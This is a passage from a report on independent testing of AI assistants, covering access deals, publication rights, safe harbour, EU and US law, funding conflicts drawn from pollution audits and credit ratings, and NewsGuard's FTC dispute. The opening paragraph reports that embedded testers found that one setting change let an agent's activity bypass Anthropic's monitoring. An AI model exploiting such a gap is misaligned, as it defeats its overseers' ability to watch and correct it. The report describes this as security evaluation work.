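Developers have begun to offer this kind of access, but for safety testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. In an earlier trial, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work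 exposed weaknesses that would have been very hard to find without technical knowledge of those systems. For example, changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely.

Testers who work on site don't always get full access. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident but couldn't query the model involved. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

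Testers also have to protect what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A consumer magazine would need similar precautions before a developer trusted it with internal records. That would be a considerable expense for a magazine that only wants to check whether an assistant gets tax rates right.

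### Clauses that protect a test's independence

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that developers have sought control over publication. A tester who signs an agreement therefore needs the right to publish without the developer's approval. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose their access and its terms.

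Denying companies a veto over a report does not guarantee the tester's independence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and confidential information. They had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the use of its information. They could also redact non-public details, and METR disclosed redactions in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

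A consumer rating would mislead readers if companies could withdraw from it unannounced. Suppose six assistants have error rates of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 24%. If the last two drop out, the average falls from 12% to 7%, and readers never learn about the assistants they most needed to avoid. The contract should allow the tester to name any company that withdraws and give the date. If the product has been released, the tester can keep testing it through an ordinary account.

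METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Those concessions were reasonable in exchange for access that outsiders had rarely had. A consumer rating can't make the same concessions, because its purpose is to compare companies.

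Developers should still have a chance to correct mistakes. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes for accuracy. An accuracy tester could do the same, but it should finalise its results before sending them. Otherwise a developer could fix the failed answers during that week and ask for a higher score. A developer also needs to see a question to challenge its mark, and the tester would have to retire any private question it revealed. Kalkar and colleagues recommend retesting after a company makes corrections and keeping unresolved disputes visible in the record.

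The agreement should also require the developer to tell the tester when it changes the model, its search tool, its instructions or its default settings. Without notice, the tester has to rely on something like the weekly check of 200 questions described earlier, which could easily miss a three-point fall in accuracy.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped the AI Evaluator Forum write, and adds some rules of its own. Under the standard, testers choose their own methods, disclose their access and funding, and state whether redactions affect their conclusions. Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable.

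SecureBio's additional rules forbid developers to train on any part of its tests. SecureBio also withholds solutions and reports only overall scores, so a company can't work on individual tasks. It keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with nobody. These precautions matter because the tester can't inspect everything a company puts into its next model, which makes a ban on training hard to enforce.

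An anonymous tester gets no special promise that the company won't train on its questions. OpenAI, for example, has used conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the customer opts out, but has not used API data unless the customer opts in. A tester who uses the app and forgets to opt out could therefore give the company private test questions for training.

### Terms of service and safe harbour

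According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), outside evaluators need both access to models and permission from developers. An accuracy tester can begin without special permission, because asking an assistant whether a parking permit costs £75 is ordinary use. Permission becomes a problem when the tester wants to ask thousands of questions automatically.

In 2025 OpenAI's consumer terms prohibited extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's prohibited access by bots or scripts except through an API key or with the company's permission. A tester who obeyed such terms had to type every question into the app by hand or use the API. Both companies have objected when testers used the API. A company that objects to API testing should let testers send questions to its app automatically.

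Some business software contracts forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the early 1980s displeased Oracle. Testers who access an AI assistant through a business contract should check for such a clause before starting.

A tester that breaks the terms can lose its account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour under which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Similar promises exist in cybersecurity, where companies invite outsiders to look for weaknesses under published rules.

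Charnock and colleagues suggest making the protection conditional on agreed methods and limits, so that it can't excuse misuse. The risk is greatest for researchers who try to make a model produce dangerous material, since that looks much like an attack. Accuracy testers need simpler terms, and the developer could publish a daily limit for automated questions to the app, allow testers to use accounts that don't identify them, and give reasons before closing an account. Small testers would benefit most, because they are least able to pay for a lawyer or absorb the loss of a month's results.

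### Can anyone compel access?

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or by other means, including to source code. The Commission may evaluate a model when the developer's information isn't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of such models.

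These powers belong to the Commission, so a charity or consumer magazine can't use them to demand access to a model. The Act also requires developers to give information to companies that build products on their models, and the accompanying code of practice calls for independent evaluators to assess severe risks. Neither creates a public test of whether assistants get everyday facts right.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a more direct route. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including harm to elections and public health. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and companies can propose other data instead.

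A university could plausibly use this law to study errors in the AI summaries of a large search engine. The law covers a separate chatbot only if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests, so a company that sells ratings would probably need a university to make the request.

American legislation is mostly about catastrophic risks. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise independent testing organisations but doesn't require developers to hire one. Connecticut is trying out a voluntary scheme with up to five testers, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months, but like the Illinois audits, these would cover catastrophic risks.

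Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, criticise this focus for neglecting more common harms. They describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An assistant that gave thousands of people the wrong deadline for a benefit would probably not meet that threshold.

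NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records that Anthropic recommended mandatory testing of models before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments. The agency wanted both internal and independent evaluation, and thought legal requirements might also be necessary.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. Forum AI cites M-26-04, the US budget office's December 2025 memo on neutral, truth-seeking models. The memo calls for vendors to provide documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and a way to report bad answers. A vendor can supply all of these without an outside test, which supports Forum AI's complaint about self-evaluation.

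An agency could instead write access into the contract. The vendor would have to let a named tester query the version that civil servants use, publish the results and receive notice of updates. These rights are much easier to secure before signing than afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside supplier, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency couldn't give them complete, credible information on time.

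## Who should pay for the tests, and who checks the testers?

A tester that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient, even with full access to the model and a guaranteed right to publish. The problem is worse if the developer also chooses the tester. Suppose three firms offer to certify an assistant and one is known for lenient marking. The developer can hire that one, and the other two will lose business until they become more lenient too, even if nobody takes a bribe. Researchers have measured this effect in pollution audits and credit ratings, and several organisations that test AI models have conflicts of interest.

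### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, the state required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost an estimated 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

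*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other half and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

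Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

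Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could pocket the higher fee, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

A similar arrangement would probably make AI testers more honest too. It is less certain that developers would respond as the plants did, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, while an accuracy tester can only publish a bad score.

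### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a company is to repay its debts, and they get most of their income from the companies they rate. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which closed the gap. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

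Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better and faster at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. The fees may have paid for better analysis. But *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay, ranked credit risks more accurately than Moody's and identified companies at risk of default sooner.

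The conflict is easier to see when a downgrade costs the rating agency's client a known amount. Some loans, for example, charge a higher interest rate if the borrower's credit rating falls. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found that when this cost was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade was 26% less likely. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. Moody's and S&P settled with the US government over inflated ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis and renewed their commitment to quality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the effect weakened afterwards.

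They also found that banks making these loans charged more interest where the conflict was greater, which suggests that the banks allowed for some of the bias in the ratings. Investors who bought the loans later, who tend to know less, demanded much less compensation for it. People reading a star rating for a chatbot would be more like these investors, since few of them would know who had paid for the rating.

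Credit rating agencies also sell advice to the companies they rate. Using payment disclosures required in India, *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that had sold the company other services rated it an average of 0.3 steps higher on the rating scale than agencies that had not. But within each rating category, companies that bought these services defaulted more often than the others, so they had not earned the higher ratings. Both effects grew with the amount paid. The same risk exists when an AI tester sells data or advice to developers.

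Charging the people who use ratings removes this problem but creates another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated a company higher if an important client of the rating agency had invested in it, and lower if the client had bet against it.

### Who could pay for AI tests?

| Source of money | Main advantage | How it could distort the results |
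|---|---|---|
| The developer hires the tester | The developer has money and can give good access | Lenient testers get more work |
| A levy on all developers | No tester depends on a single developer | Developers could cut the whole budget if they disliked the results |
| Government | A large and potentially steady budget | Officials could discourage questions whose answers embarrass them |
| Charity | The tester doesn't need to sell anything | Donors may have ties to developers or lose interest |
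| Subscribers | The tester works for people who use the results | Important subscribers may have interests of their own, and alarming results may sell better |
| Selling data or services to developers | The tester can fund public tests from its own business | Clients may get easier marks, and bad results may help sell the tester's services |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out the most detailed proposal for a levy. It suggests that leading developers could pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie put top companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They designed the fund for safety assessments, but a similar levy could fund an accuracy rating at a lower cost. Common Sense Media's institute for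 children's AI started with $20 million a year, less than half of what the largest spender would pay.

The fund would select and pay the testers, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications, replace testers who had worked with one company for a set period, and give testers a protected way to report interference. The plan also calls for the four-eyes principle, under which a second person approves important decisions. It has much in common with Gujarat's central pool, but has no equivalent of the unannounced repeat measurements used there.

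The fund's main weakness is that developers would join voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. A company that disliked its results could stop paying, and if several did so together, the fund might soften its tests to survive. A legal duty to pay would prevent this. Without one, developers could at least commit, before seeing any results, to five years of payments.

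Government funding can be steadier, but an accuracy test will include questions about the government. A minister who controls the budget may not want a tester to mark down assistants for repeating the minister's misleading claim about hospital waiting lists. Parliament could reduce this risk by fixing the budget for several years and letting an independent board choose the questions.

Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable funding too unpredictable and small to support a large testing system. It is also not always independent of the industry, since AI companies help fund Common Sense Media's institute. A charity could still support a modest accuracy test, especially if it has many donors and publishes how much each one gives.

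Subscribers are in principle the best source of funding, and consumer magazines have relied on them for decades. But people who use a free chatbot may not pay to find out how accurate it is, and results that only subscribers can read won't help everyone else. Large customers such as hospitals and banks could jointly pay for tests in their own fields and publish the results.

Insurers could also contribute, as they do for American crash tests. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to developers whose models have had credible outside tests, but they concede that the risks of AI are hard to price. It may be easier to start with the insurers of accountants and law firms, because these insurers have to pay when a professional fails to check a wrong answer from an AI model and a client loses money as a result.

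### What today's testers stand to gain

All the main testers have competing interests. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants, which gives them a reason to mark harshly. They also have a stake in how assistants use their journalism, which part of the EBU and BBC's 2025 report covers. The EBU and BBC hid the assistants' names from the markers, but that can't remove a prejudice against assistants in general.

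NewsGuard earns money from subscriptions and from licensing its ratings of news sites and its catalogue of false claims. It does not accept fees from the publishers it rates, and its ethics policy forbids them. But AI companies are now among its licensees, so it can sell them a remedy for the failures its audits expose. Licensing the catalogue might also help a developer do better in the next audit, because NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims it has debunked.

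In June 2026 NewsGuard also launched a chatbot that answers only from sources NewsGuard considers reliable. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said that other models' susceptibility to foreign disinformation was one reason "we saw an opening in the market" (Stelter, *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*). To promote the product, NewsGuard cites its August 2025 finding that leading models spread false claims 35% of the time, although its January 2026 audit found a lower rate of about 28%.

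NewsGuard now competes with the assistants it tests, so its results need the same caution as a developer's tests of its rivals. It argues that its business depends entirely on being trustworthy. That gives it a real incentive to be fair, but credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect. There is no sign that NewsGuard became harsher after the launch. Its tests of Western chatbots that summer found slightly lower failure rates than in January, though the two sets of tests weren't strictly comparable.

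Forum AI's business is most like that of the Indian rating agencies. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that it evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee and supplies AI companies with training data. Forum AI says that when it finds gaps across several systems, its experts write original content to fill them. Poor test results could therefore help it win clients, and it would then have a reason to score those clients leniently.

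Forum AI's investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, whose assistant was not in NewsBench. The investment may not be the reason, since Forum AI tested four of the most-used chatbots and also left out Copilot and Meta AI. But Forum AI announced NewsBench as an "independent audit" without mentioning the investment. In its favour, it published a white paper on its methods.

According to Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, developers that evaluate their own models face "an inescapable conflict of interest". Forum AI wants certifiers to have no financial stake in the outcome, so under its own rule it couldn't certify a company that invests in it or buys its data.

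Google and OpenAI write benchmarks that rank their rivals' models as well as their own, and they choose what to measure. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has model developers among its members. Sharing control makes it harder for one company to bias a test in its own favour, but the members may all prefer a test that makes the whole industry look good.

These interests don't show that any particular result is wrong. A tester should publish its income from each developer, its investors and any competing products next to the scores, so that readers can decide how much checking the results need.

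### Checking the testers

The simplest check is for testers to publish their method, the full answers and the marks. Outsiders can then find mistakes without the testers' help. Testers who use private questions need to retire them regularly and have an outside auditor, as described earlier.

A second team can also look for favouritism. Suppose a tester has rated four assistants, and the developer of one of them is its client. The second team takes 200 answers that the tester passed from each assistant and re-marks them without seeing the names. It fails 10% of the client's answers, but only 4% of the 600 answers from the other three. The gap is:

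10% − 4% = 6 percentage points

Its standard error is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 600) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The tester may have favoured its client, but the client's errors could also be harder to spot. If each answer takes five minutes to check, re-marking all 800 would take about 67 hours, which even a small organisation could manage.

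Re-marking can't show whether the questions themselves favoured the client. To check that, the second team has to write new questions on the same subjects and repeat the whole test. This costs much more, so once a year may be enough. Somebody other than the tester should choose and pay the second team. Otherwise the tester could pick a lenient checker, just as the plants in Gujarat could pick a lenient auditor.

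Developers also need a way to complain. NewsGuard's procedure for news sites is a good starting point. NewsGuard asks a site for comment if the site may fail one of its criteria, publishes any complaint about the rating, answers it publicly and makes corrections when it agrees. But NewsGuard's own leaders answer the complaints. A tester has an obvious reason to defend its own marks, so an outside panel should decide disputes that the tester and the developer can't resolve.

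Accreditation is a more formal check. To be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory has to satisfy a national body that it is competent and impartial. It has to use valid methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep proper records and deal with complaints. Laboratories also compare their results with one another, for example by testing samples of the same material. AI testers could similarly mark the same 200 answers and publish how often they disagreed.

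Accreditation applies to particular kinds of test, so buyers need to check what it covers. *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, from the British standards body BSI, advertises independent testing for organisations that have adapted a language model for their own use. BSI says three accreditation bodies recognise it as a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. This accreditation does not show that BSI measures accuracy well. The advertisement also tells customers to "Prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted", although they might fail the test.

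Even a laboratory accredited for accuracy tests could ask unrepresentative questions. Assessors can check that the laboratory follows a sound method and marks consistently, but they can't decide for the public whether questions about tax should count for more than questions about sport. Accreditation would be most useful for ruling out careless testers, and for giving schools and government departments a minimum standard to require in contracts.

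### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Some people object to any organisation that rates the truth of what others publish. They fear it will present its political opinions as facts, and that companies will use its ratings to silence its opponents. NewsGuard's dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, shows how serious the consequences can be. The dispute concerns NewsGuard's ratings of news sites, not its tests of chatbots.

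Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to avoid advertising on unreliable sites. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chairman, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records from the company dating back to 2018, including records of its methods, its customers and its communications with them. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC in January 2026 to withdraw the demand.

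In March, the FTC refused to quash its civil investigative demand to NewsGuard. Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to withhold business from certain publishers. The demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding, and other recipients had not published work like NewsGuard's. To Ferguson, this showed that the FTC was not punishing NewsGuard for its ratings.

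NewsGuard (2026) had already sued in February, claiming that the FTC had designed the demand to "burden and bleed" the company, violating its right to free speech. The lawsuit also challenged a condition of the merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, which in effect barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

In April the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records. It told the court that a settlement with three more advertising companies had made them unnecessary, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The settlement stopped those companies from directing advertisers' money according to views on "the veracity of news reporting" unless an advertiser explicitly asked them to. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made the damage worse because the company would lose more customers. The judge refused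 to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. A lawyer for NewsGuard said this was because the company had not shown irreparable harm.

NewsGuard appealed. In early October, appeal judges questioned its lawyer about the harm from the investigation and the merger settlement, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The legal blog Notice & Comment describes a similar case, in which a court had blocked the FTC's demand for records from the campaign group Media Matters after finding that the demand was probably retaliation. In October 2025 the appeals court voted 2–1 to leave that block in place during the appeal.

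The FTC is right that competitors can break the law by agreeing to boycott a publisher, even if the rating they rely on is accurate. But its settlement also bars an advertising company acting alone from steering a client's money away from a site the company considers untruthful, unless the client asks. That seriously restricts the market for ratings, whether or not the FTC meant to punish NewsGuard.

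An AI accuracy rating could cause a similar dispute, especially if schools or government departments used it to choose assistants and one with a known political leaning scored badly. The tester can reduce the risk by scoring checkable facts separately from political balance, publishing the evidence for each mark, and letting each customer decide independently what to buy. It would also need money for lawyers. NewsGuard told the FTC that the legal cost of responding to the demand was more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. A small charity with a similar bill might have to stop testing, even if it eventually won.
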